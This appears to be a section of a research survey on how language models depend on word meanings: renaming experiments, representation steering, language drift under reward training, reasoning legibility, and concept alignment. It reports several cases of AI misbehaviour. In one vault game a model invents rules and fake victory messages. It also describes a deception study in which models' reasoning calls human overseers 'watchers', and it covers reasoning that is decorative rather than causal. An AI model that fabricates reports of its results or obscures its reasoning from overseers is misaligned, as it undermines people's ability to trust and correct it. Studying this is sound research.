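### Frontier models and random names

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They created 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects. For comparison, they used Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of an international competition in 2023. Conventional planning programs search through the rules and treat every name as an arbitrary label.

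| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The strongest model lost the least performance, but stronger models did not always lose less. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer ordinary problems than GPT-5 but kept more of its performance. Changing the names affected Gemini 3.1 Pro almost as little as it affected the planning program, but the model used considerably more reasoning, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Part of that increase may be due to random strings, which usually take more tokens than common words. The extra length can also cause failures if a model reaches its limit before it finds a plan.

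Recall of familiar puzzles probably explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance with random names. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently identified four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, its total should have fallen more on the problems it didn't recognise. But the total fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 on the recognised problems and from 141 to 134 on the others.

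### Games with renamed rules

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tests whether a model can follow a game's rules, a simpler task than planning how to reach a goal. The 35 games included chess, checkers and a version of Pac-Man, with rules written in a formal logic language. The model read the rules and a series of five moves, then had to list every fact about the resulting position. The table shows how often it got the whole position right.

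| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered terms ("term1", "term2") | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

All four models did best with the original names and worst with ordinary words unrelated to the game. A word such as "forest" gives a model no less information about the rules than a random string does, so the extra loss must come from the word's existing associations. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that its everyday meaning conflicts with the rules. They attribute Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower score with numbered terms to the terms' similarity, since "term12" is easy to confuse with "term21".

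The effect of random strings depends on how strictly the model's answers are scored. The researchers also measured the overlap between the model's list of facts and the correct list, dividing the number of facts in both lists by the number in at least one. If the correct position has 20 facts and the model gives 19 of those and one false one, the overlap is 19/21, or about 0.90, but the position still counts as wrong when the whole list must match. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average overlap was 0.898 with random strings and 0.865 with the original names. The random strings therefore seem to have made small errors more common without making the model lose track of the game.

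Such errors accumulate over several moves. With numbered terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9 percentage points less likely to get the position right after one move and 18 points less likely after ten.

Familiar words can also cause errors in games whose wording has not been changed. The written rules of a farming game left out two constraints about goods a player already holds, which most readers would assume from common sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked directly. But when the two Gemini models worked out positions in the game, they behaved as if the missing rules were there, and so gave wrong answers. A person who knew about farms and markets might well make the same mistake.

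### Which replacement words do most harm

The choice of replacement matters because a misleading word can be worse than a meaningless one. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this by writing the same Blocksworld rules with twenty different sets of words. They kept the prompt format the same, so differences between the sets can't come from the style of the rules. The table lists some of the sets, with QwQ-32B's accuracy on each.

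| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plant | harvest | nurture | prune | 5% |
| open | close | connect | disconnect | 5% |
| prosecute | acquit | testify | appeal | 14% |
| construct | demolish | reinforce | collapse | 25% |
| chop | serve | season | taste | 27% |
| flixate | grample | chonder | sprill | 29% |
| attack | succumb | overcome | feast | 33% |
| illuminate | silence | distill | divest | 47% |
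| whisper | banish | entangle | unmask | 48% |
| tltezi | jchntg | deesdu | xavirm | 65% |

The researchers conclude that words which belong together are the hardest to reinterpret. In gardening, planting comes before harvesting, and a model has to override that order. "Open" and "close" suggest that one action undoes the other. The results fit this explanation at the extremes but not throughout. The cooking words also form a coherent set, yet models did about as well with them as with invented words such as "flixate". Models also did no better with the invented words than with "whisper" and "banish", although they should have if misleading meanings were the only obstacle.

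When the names were random strings, QwQ-32B identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the names directly, using about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included a version of the puzzle with random strings, and they left this set out of their main analysis.

Invented words caused a different problem in an interactive game. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) put a model in a sealed vault with locked doors. The model could search the doors for keys and fragments, and combining the right two fragments made a machine that could produce any missing key. To stop the model from using its knowledge of other games, the researchers gave the doors, keys, fragments and machine arbitrary names. They tested Claude Opus on the same vaults with three kinds of name, running 40 games with each kind.

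With pronounceable invented words, such as "mifkand", the model made up rules that the game did not have. In one run it reported a hint, which the game never gave, about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph". It then described a sphere that reset the vault and a "wardbane" that would destroy the sphere. In some runs it also wrote its own victory messages. It still opened all the doors in 24 of the 40 games, often by searching until it had every key. With single letters as names, it succeeded in 26 games and made up nothing. With random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", it succeeded in none, because it lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist.

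The difference between 24 and 26 could easily be chance, so the false rules didn't measurably lower the score. But they do show that an invented word can still carry associations for a language model. "Mifkand" has no dictionary meaning, but it looks like a word from a fantasy game, and the model continued the story to match. "Blicket" has no such associations for DRRN. A renaming test for language models may therefore need one version with single letters and another with nonsense words. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues didn't report results with ordinary names, so their experiment can't show how much the familiar words would have helped.

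Of the replacements for familiar words, random strings gave the best results in the rule-following test and the worst in the vault. This may be because Świechowski and colleagues asked for one answer with all the rules in view, whereas the vault required the model to reproduce the names exactly over dozens of turns.

### How "attack" comes to mean "pick up"

QwQ-32B solved a third of the puzzles in which "attack" meant "pick up", so it must sometimes have overcome the word's usual meaning. Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for this change in its internal vectors. At regular points in the model's written reasoning, they averaged its vectors for recent mentions of each action. They then subtracted the average over all four actions, which removes whatever the actions have in common:

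centred vector for "attack" = vector for "attack" − average vector for the four actions

If the model learns what "attack" does, the vector for "attack" should come to resemble the vector for "illuminate" in another version of the puzzle, because each word means "pick up" in its own version. The similarity rose as the model reasoned and levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the point where the model typically stopped examining single actions and began trying to combine them into plans.

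The researchers also averaged the vectors for the same action over all the sets of words, to get a representation not tied to any particular word. Each action's vector grew more similar to the average for its own action and less similar to the averages for the others. The second change adds little to the first, because the four centred averages sum to zero, so an action's dot products with them must also sum to zero. If the dot product with the matching average rises to 0.6, the other three must average −0.2.

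More surprisingly, the model's vector for "pick up" also changed as the model reasoned about the ordinary puzzles. It started out almost unrelated to the vectors that the disguised actions eventually reached, then moved towards them. So even with familiar words, the model seems to develop a representation of what the action does in the particular puzzle, different from the one it started with.

Reward training does not seem to be the source of this ability. The researchers gave QwQ-32B's reasoning to its base model, which had not been trained to reason, and measured the base model's vectors as it read. The vectors converged in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. A base model from another developer showed the same pattern. During pretraining, models apparently learn to adjust a word's representation to its context, and reward training teaches them to write the thousands of tokens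 that provide the context. But the base models were reading reasoning they had not written, so this doesn't show that they could have worked out the new meanings themselves.

### Testing whether the new representations matter

To check whether QwQ-32B uses these representations, Kharlapenko and colleagues altered them, a method known as steering. They took vectors from a late stage of successful attempts and mixed them into an early stage of new ones, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. If h is the model's own vector for a mention of an action and v is the late vector for that action, the replacement is

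h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

which they then rescaled to the length of h. If the late vectors contain a better understanding of the actions, the model should solve more puzzles.

With the words "attack" and "feast", accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 44%. This was one of the best results, and it came from changing the network at the layer (stage) that worked best. Averaged over 14 sets of words, three of eight comparisons showed gains that were significant at the 5% level, of between 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points. The evidence for these gains is thin, because none would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. However, accuracy rose on average in all eight comparisons, and adding random vectors at one of the same layers didn't help.

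Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Subtracting the representations that the model had developed lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. The researchers also replaced the model's vectors for the actions with averages not tied to any particular word, and the model did better when each action got its own average than when they shuffled the averages. However, mixing in the vectors of the wrong actions at later layers improved accuracy about as much as mixing in the right ones, and the researchers can't fully explain why. Overall, the new representations probably help the model, but they account for only a small part of its success or failure.

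### The reverse of indifference

The language models in these experiments use the meanings of words when they act. They did worse when familiar words were replaced, even though the rules stayed the same and every name remained distinct. They did worst when the replacements had strong meanings of their own. The hash agent, by contrast, played as well with codes as DRRN did with English. These experiments provide more direct evidence than the comparison between those two agents, because the same model played with both the original and the replacement words.

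An agent can depend on the meaning of words without being skilled at using it. A person who reads that "attack" requires "harmony" can decide to ignore what the words usually suggest, but QwQ-32B often couldn't do this, even after writing 16,000 tokens. The planning program had no such difficulty because it has no expectations about words.

As models improve, the gap may become harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems with random names. A model could show such a small drop because it ignores meaning, or because it uses meaning when it helps but can manage without it. Counting solved problems can't distinguish these explanations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's extra reasoning points to the second. A solver that ignored the names' meaning should need no more reasoning when they change, except to handle longer strings.

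All the planning and rule-following tests also state the rules in full, so familiar names are helpful but not necessary. In a text game the rules are hidden, and the word "lantern" may be the player's only clue that an object will make the cellar safe. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that names matter less when the same information is available elsewhere. A language model wrote programs that simulate small partially observable worlds, using a description and a few examples of play. Replacing the category names in its programming template with generic ones made no detectable difference to performance. The model did worse when the researchers withheld more of the information identifying things in the world.

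The ALFWorld experiment by Gu, Li and colleagues also fits this, since their untrained model performed only slightly worse when the action names were meaningless but the descriptions of the actions remained. A language model's performance would probably drop much more if everything in an unfamiliar text game were renamed, including the words in the descriptions.

### How far this resembles people

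In the rule-following test, the agents did best with familiar names and worst with misleading ones, the same order as in the human results from the video game. The agents' extra reasoning is also similar to how people needed more time with plain blocks.

The resemblance has limits. Misleading pictures slowed people down, but people could try things and see what happened. Mystery Blocksworld gives a model no such feedback, so it has to find its mistakes by rereading the rules. The vault did respond to every command, but the model sometimes invented messages in place of the ones it had received. The human experiments showed nothing similar, though they weren't designed to detect it.

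None of these renaming studies included human participants. People might also find it confusing to "feast" one block from another, and some would surely give up. But most adults could write down that "attack" means "pick up" and then solve the ordinary puzzle, which takes six moves in the example. Their accuracy would then recover almost completely. QwQ-32B's representations moved toward such a translation as it reasoned, but its accuracy stayed more than 60 points below its score on the ordinary version.

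## Whether reward training keeps a model's words to their ordinary meanings

QwQ-32B worked out what "attack" meant in a block puzzle by writing thousands of words of reasoning. Developers train such models partly with reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and usually ignores the reasoning. The model writes this reasoning for itself, and nobody sets the meanings of its words the way the writers of *Zork I* set the meaning of "lantern" in their game. Language drift occurs when the language a model writes moves away from ordinary human use. It differs from semantic degeneration, which is a change in how an encoder represents the words it reads.

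### Codes that agents develop together

Agents can learn to communicate from reward without any human language. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents in a simulated space with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the red landmark. The agents shared one reward and could send each other any of 20 symbols with no assigned meaning. Helped by an extra reward for keeping the vocabulary small, they developed separate symbols for actions, colours and fellow agents. The symbol for "go to" usually came first, because the listener could start moving before it knew the destination. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it.

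Those agents' words had no ordinary meanings to begin with. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) also tested speakers that started with some English. A speaker described one of two similar pictures, and a listener had to pick the right one. The table shows how often the agent that had trained with the speaker picked correctly, and how often a person did.

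| Speaker | Agent listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Model trained on human captions, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on reward | 82% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned on reward, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen caption model, with reward used only to choose among its captions | 83% | 86% |

People who received the invented code did no better than chance. Fine-tuning on reward made the caption model slightly better at communicating with its partner but much worse at communicating with people. Freezing the caption model and using reward only to choose among its sentences improved communication with both.

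Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down, as when a speaker produced "it is camping camping". In semantic drift, a word no longer fits what it describes, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is harder to spot because the sentence can be grammatical and true. One speaker produced "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and its partner still chose correctly. The two had apparently come to use the sentence to signal some other difference between the pictures, and a person had no way of knowing what it was.

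*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) gives a clear example of reward changing what a word means. In its strategy game, one network chose from 500 common English instructions and another carried them out. After learning from human players, the pair won 30.3% of games. Joint training on wins raised this to 65.7%, but the second network then sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so the misreading helped the pair win.

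They also proved that drift can occur in a much simpler game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square. Let i be the chance that the instructor sends the right message, and e the chance that the executor takes it literally. Training raises e if i is above ½ and lowers it if i is below ½, and e affects i in the same way. If i + e starts below 1, the pair ends up with every message reversed. For example, if i starts at 0.3 and e at 0.6, the pair will learn to use "push red" for the blue button and will win every time.

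The remedy was to pair one executor with several instructors that had different tasks. In the simple game, adding a second task with the opposite pairing of shapes and buttons prevents the reversal, provided that e starts above ½ and both instructors start alike. The two tasks at first push the executor in opposite directions, so the instructors adapt to how it interprets the words. In the strategy game, training on several sets of rules reduced drift but did not eliminate it, and raised the win rate to 76.5%.

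### Reasoning in two languages

The same question arose with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct answers and use of a required format. The model reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese.

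For the next version, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that this reward caused "a slight degradation" in performance. Such a loss may be avoidable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small model stopped keeping to the intended language when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for language consistency fixed this without lowering accuracy.

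### Measuring distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, asked whether pressure to get answers right is enough to cause drift. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Here P is the probability that people would write a particular combination of reasoning and answer after the prompt x, and π is the probability that the model would. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from P by adding up P × ln(P/π) over every possible combination of reasoning and answer.

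Suppose there are only two ways to finish "She lit the …", and people write "lamp" half the time and "lantern" half the time. If a model writes "lamp" 10% of the time and "lantern" 90%, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51

If the model did exactly as people do, the result would be 0. If it wrote "lamp" only 0.1% of the time, the result would be 2.76. The result grows without limit as the probability of writing "lamp" approaches zero.

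The last case shows a weakness of the definition, because a model that always wrote "lantern" would have infinite drift even though "She lit the lantern" is good English. The measure rises when a model stops writing things that people would write, whether it writes nonsense instead or a narrower range of ordinary sentences. Sullivan and Koller also leave open whether mixing languages counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too.

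### What the three theorems establish

**Rewarding only the answer allows unlimited drift.** The expected reward is the probability that the model answers correctly, whatever reasoning it writes first. The proof uses an extreme policy that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time. A mixture of 10% starting model and 90% extreme policy is right 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 100% = 92% of the time. Nearly every text that people would write is now a tenth as likely, so drift has risen by about ln 10, or 2.3. With only 0.1% of the starting model left, the rise is about 6.9. Reducing that share further keeps raising both the reward and the drift, and the drift has no upper limit.

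**Supervised fine-tuning limits drift.** In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example texts, including their reasoning. Its loss rises steeply if it gives a very low probability to something in the examples. In the lamp example, suppose the training texts use each word half the time and the model starts at 10% for "lamp". If its loss never rises above where it started, its probability for "lamp" stays between 10% and 90%. The general proof assumes that every possible text has some chance of appearing in the training data. The limit on drift can still be very large, because it depends on the text that the training data most underrepresents compared with human writing.

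**Any cap on drift also caps reward.** People sometimes give wrong answers, so those answers have some probability under P. A model with the highest possible reward would never give them, which makes its drift infinite by this definition. Any model with finite drift therefore gets less than the maximum reward, and raising the cap on drift always allows a somewhat higher reward.

A model can satisfy the third theorem by changing only its answers, so the theorem is less worrying than it sounds. Suppose that, after some piece of reasoning, people give the right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%. A model that writes the same reasoning but is right 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a drift of 1.06. Capping drift at about 1 would in this case make the model get roughly one more answer in a million wrong.

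Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone could change but argue that this is still language drift. On some problems, people usually write faulty reasoning followed by a wrong answer. A model that kept the faulty reasoning but followed it with the right answer would no longer be using the words as people do. But if people occasionally reason correctly on such a problem, the model could instead learn to write that kind of reasoning every time. The definition would count this as drift too, even though each word kept its ordinary meaning.

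The theorem also doesn't establish how much a realistic cap would reduce reward, and Sullivan and Koller have not tested this experimentally. They suggest that such a reduction may explain DeepSeek's slight loss of performance. In experiments with communicating agents, some methods have avoided this trade-off. When Jacob and colleagues trained agents on several tasks, the agents' language drifted less and they usually won more games. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, periodically had a pretrained agent imitate a copy of itself that had trained on the task. This also reduced drift and improved performance.

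### An experiment with three small models

To see whether drift happens in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. All three were base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems with written solutions. They trained each model separately with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning on the solutions, using five random seeds for each method, for 30 runs in total.

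They couldn't compute drift directly, because nobody knows the full probabilities of human language. They measured legibility instead, as follows:

1. A trained model wrote its reasoning and an answer.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length.
3. Three other small models read each partial text, without the original question, and guessed the answer.
4. A guess counted as correct if it matched the answer the trained model had given, even if that answer was wrong.

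The researchers then repeated this with different readers. For each model, the readers were the four models from the other runs of the same kind of training, RLVR or supervised fine-tuning. The last two columns of the table summarise the difference in legibility between the two kinds of training over all ten cut-off points. A negative number means the RLVR text was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | Legibility gap, other models as readers | Legibility gap, sibling runs as readers |
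|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

After RLVR, text written by Llama and Gemma was harder to follow, but Qwen's was not. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to Qwen already being able to do the task. The base models often answered a question and then invented another, so the accuracy before training counts a response as correct if either its first or its last answer was right. The reward counted only the last answer, and by that measure Qwen's accuracy rose from 20% to 79%. About two-thirds of that gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn new ways of solving problems, and the researchers think new ways of writing arose as a side effect.

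In the last column, the Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR had more trouble reading their siblings than the fine-tuned models did, which suggests that separate runs drifted in different directions. The readers' skill at maths could also explain part of this, because Llama and Gemma were less accurate after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, while Qwen was more accurate, and the gaps follow the same pattern. But when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, the gaps were −0.15 for Llama and −0.14 for Gemma, so skill doesn't seem to explain them. In the same comparison, Qwen's lead shrank from 0.56 to 0.39.

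The experiment compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning rather than with the base models. Fine-tuning on clear written solutions may have made Llama easier to follow, which could produce a gap even if RLVR had changed nothing. The conclusion about unfamiliar tasks is also less certain because it rests on comparing Qwen with two other models, which differ from it in more than their initial skill at maths.

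The legibility test also depends on when information appears in the text. In one example, a man sells DVDs to several customers. The fine-tuned Llama starts calculating at once, while the RLVR version first restates how many customers there were. A reader who sees only half of the text gets less useful information from the RLVR version, even though every word has its usual meaning.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a similar method on 12 larger models and more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning. Two weaker models tried to finish each task from part of the stronger model's text. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for how much its text helped them. Across all 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to write slightly less helpful text (correlation −0.39). But Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for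 third in accuracy, ranked first and third for helpfulness. A model can therefore perform well and still write text that weaker models can use. Both models also wrote at length and repeated themselves a lot, so the method partly measures how thoroughly a model explains its steps.

### Why training may stay close to where it began

The proof that drift can be unlimited shows that models with high reward and strange reasoning exist. It counts any series of models whose reward never decreases as a possible training run, whether or not a real training method would produce it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to produce solutions close to the starting model.

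Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and using software tools. They rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. The model's scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as it learned, whereas supervised fine-tuning to the same skill level on the new tasks lowered those scores substantially. The amount of forgetting depended closely on the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task.

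The reason is that the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose that it writes ordinary English and gets the right answer 30% of the time, writes gibberish and gets the right answer 0.1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Keeping only the successes gives 99.7% English and 0.3% gibberish. Successful English is still 300 times as common as successful gibberish, because both earn the same reward. The extreme policy in the proof of unlimited drift would switch entirely to gibberish, but the reward doesn't favor that switch. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of training ends at the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one.

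This fits the result for Qwen in Sullivan and Koller's experiment, and the same reasoning suggests how a harder task could lead to drift. Suppose a model writes ordinary reasoning in 99% of its attempts and something odd in the other 1%, and that it succeeds in 1% of the ordinary attempts and half of the odd ones. About a third of its successes then contain odd text. Chance may also matter when successes are rare. If the only successful attempt in a batch happens to contain an odd phrase, training will make that phrase more likely, and a run with another seed may pick up a different one.

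Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues, who measured how far a model moved from its starting point. It led to more legible text in the study by Sullivan and Koller, who were interested in the model's distance from human language. Both results can hold, because training on clearly written solutions can move a model further from where it started and closer to how people write. Neither study shows what happens in the largest models. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test any, and their theorem depends on assumptions that a neural network may not meet.

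### Odd style, changed meaning and text that does no work

Reports of strange reasoning often combine problems with different implications. A model's style may be odd even though its words keep their ordinary meanings. Sullivan and Koller quote an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge". The original wording is tiresome to read, but a programmer could work it out.

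A change of meaning is more serious because the text may look normal. In one GSM8K problem, a man takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. The RLVR version of Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" but eventually gave the correct grooming price, $70. In another problem, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" where it should have subtracted 2 from 25. Sullivan and Koller see the first example as a shift in what the words refer to, but it could also be a slip, since one example can't show whether the model regularly uses "the cost of the dog" that way.

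Some evidence suggests that larger models use some words with consistent meanings. According to The Decoder, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that certain words appeared unusually often in models' reasoning. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, a fairly stable meaning that a reader could learn, but the meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" changed from one use to the next.

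Some of the text a model writes may have no function. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* discusses a phrase from OpenAI's o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that the model learned to write this because it was more efficient than English, since an efficient code probably wouldn't repeat a word. The commenter thinks it more likely that nothing rewarded o3 for keeping to a humanlike style. Another post, *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains of Thought*, lists six possible causes of such text, including a language better suited to the task, useless by-products of training and gradual drift. More than one could contribute to the same text.

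Whether people can read a model's reasoning is a poor guide to whether that reasoning affects its answer. According to Sullivan and Koller, a 2025 study by Jose found that removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably lowered the models' performance. Conversely, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven leading models and found that in about a fifth of trials, the reasoning looked like a complete derivation but the error didn't change the answer. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites several studies in which rewarding correct answers improved accuracy without making the answers depend more on the written reasoning.

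Sullivan and Koller tested whether the content of their own models' reasoning affected the answers. They replaced a model's reasoning with text of similar length that it had written for another problem. For the RLVR versions of Llama, this lowered the probability of the original answer by about 0.6 to 0.7 on average. The content of the reasoning, including anything odd in it, therefore affected the answer.

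A similar test could show what role a single strange word plays in a model's reasoning. Researchers could delete "watchers" throughout the reasoning, or replace it with "human overseers", and let the model continue from there. If deleting the word changes what the model does but replacing it doesn't, the word probably means "human overseers" to the model. If neither changes what the model does, the word may play no part in its reasoning.

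## Why shared concepts matter for aligning autonomous agents

In a short ethical note at the end of their paper, Yao and colleagues explained why it matters whether agents use words as people do. Autonomous agents could affect society, they wrote, so the agents' understanding of the world and their objectives should match people's. Humans use language to convey concepts and make decisions, and the hashing results suggested that reward-trained agents might not understand language in the same way. The note doesn't explain how a difference in understanding would lead to a difference in objectives. The implied argument seems to be:

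1. Autonomous agents should pursue objectives that match those of the people they affect.
2. People usually state their objectives in words, which express human concepts.
3. An agent that doesn't use those words as people do may pursue something other than what they meant.
4. Agents trained on reward may not use words as people do.
5. Such agents may therefore pursue objectives that nobody intended.

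This argument applies to the ALFWorld agents, which received goals in words and often failed when "novel" replaced "book" in the goal. It doesn't apply directly to DRRN or HASH, which learn from points and are never told their objective. The danger with them is that the points also fit objectives that people didn't intend.

### Why values depend on concepts

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. In one of their examples, a young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and thinks the tall glass has more juice. The child and the adult may both want to share the juice fairly, but they will disagree about what is fair because the child doesn't yet have the adult's concept of volume.

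A person and an agent can use the same word for different concepts. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. A robot that used this classifier would avoid snow if it were told to stay away from wolves.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and all three fit what the linguist has seen. Reward is similarly ambiguous because an agent sees only which situations earned points, not what the designer valued about them.

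### Inferring the wrong values from sensible behaviour

An earlier paper gives a more precise version of the argument. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with someone's behaviour and infers what they find rewarding. If ζ is the path a person took and R is a possible set of rewards, the observer calculates

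P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To work out P(ζ | R), the probability that someone with those rewards would take that path, the standard method assumes that the person knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues replace this assumption with a second unknown, T̃, which they call the person's construal. It describes how the person thinks their actions will turn out:

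P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. An observer watches her in three neighbourhoods. In one, she can reach the bakery from the street. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard that she can enter only through a building. The buildings are unlocked, but Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the bakery once and to the restaurant twice.

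The following numbers are invented. People choose their favourite place 95% of the time if they think they can reach both, and always choose the only place they think they can reach. At the start, the observer thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and that there is a 50% chance she knows about the doors.

| Alice's preference | Does she know the buildings are unlocked? | Probability of her three choices |
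|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0024 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0451 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the doors compares only the top two rows and concludes with 95% confidence that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who considers all four rows gives a 91% probability that she prefers the bakery. Alice acted sensibly every time, so the mistake comes entirely from the observer's assumption.

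Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much performance could differ between policies learned with and without modelling the person's construal:

γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

Here |R|max is the largest possible reward for one step. The mismatch ranges from 0 to 2 and measures how far the person's expectations are from the truth in the worst case. If Alice is certain that an open door is locked, the mismatch is 2. With γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the limit is then 180. But total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, so the difference can never exceed 20. The limit is therefore too loose to be useful in a case like Alice's, and the simulations are better evidence.

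In the simulations, a walker crossed mazes containing large blocks, some of which had lighter squares, called notches, that the walker could pass through. One walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but treated the notches as solid, which left it no route to the pink goal in two of three mazes. The standard method inferred with confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The method that also inferred the walker's construal of the maze correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

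The researchers then showed the paths to 100 people. At least 98% correctly identified the preferred goal in three of the four scenarios, and 70% did so in the difficult one. Across the scenarios, their answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the method that modelled construals and at 0.76 with those of the standard method, but four scenarios are too few to draw a strong conclusion from the difference. The instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that people can use this explanation but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

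Alice knows what an unlocked building is, so she arguably has the right concepts and lacks only a fact. The successful observer also didn't share the walker's view of the maze, since it knew the notches were open and worked out that the walker didn't know this. These results support a slightly different requirement from shared concepts, that an AI system should be able to represent how a person sees a situation even when the system sees it differently.

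### The agent that learned to go right

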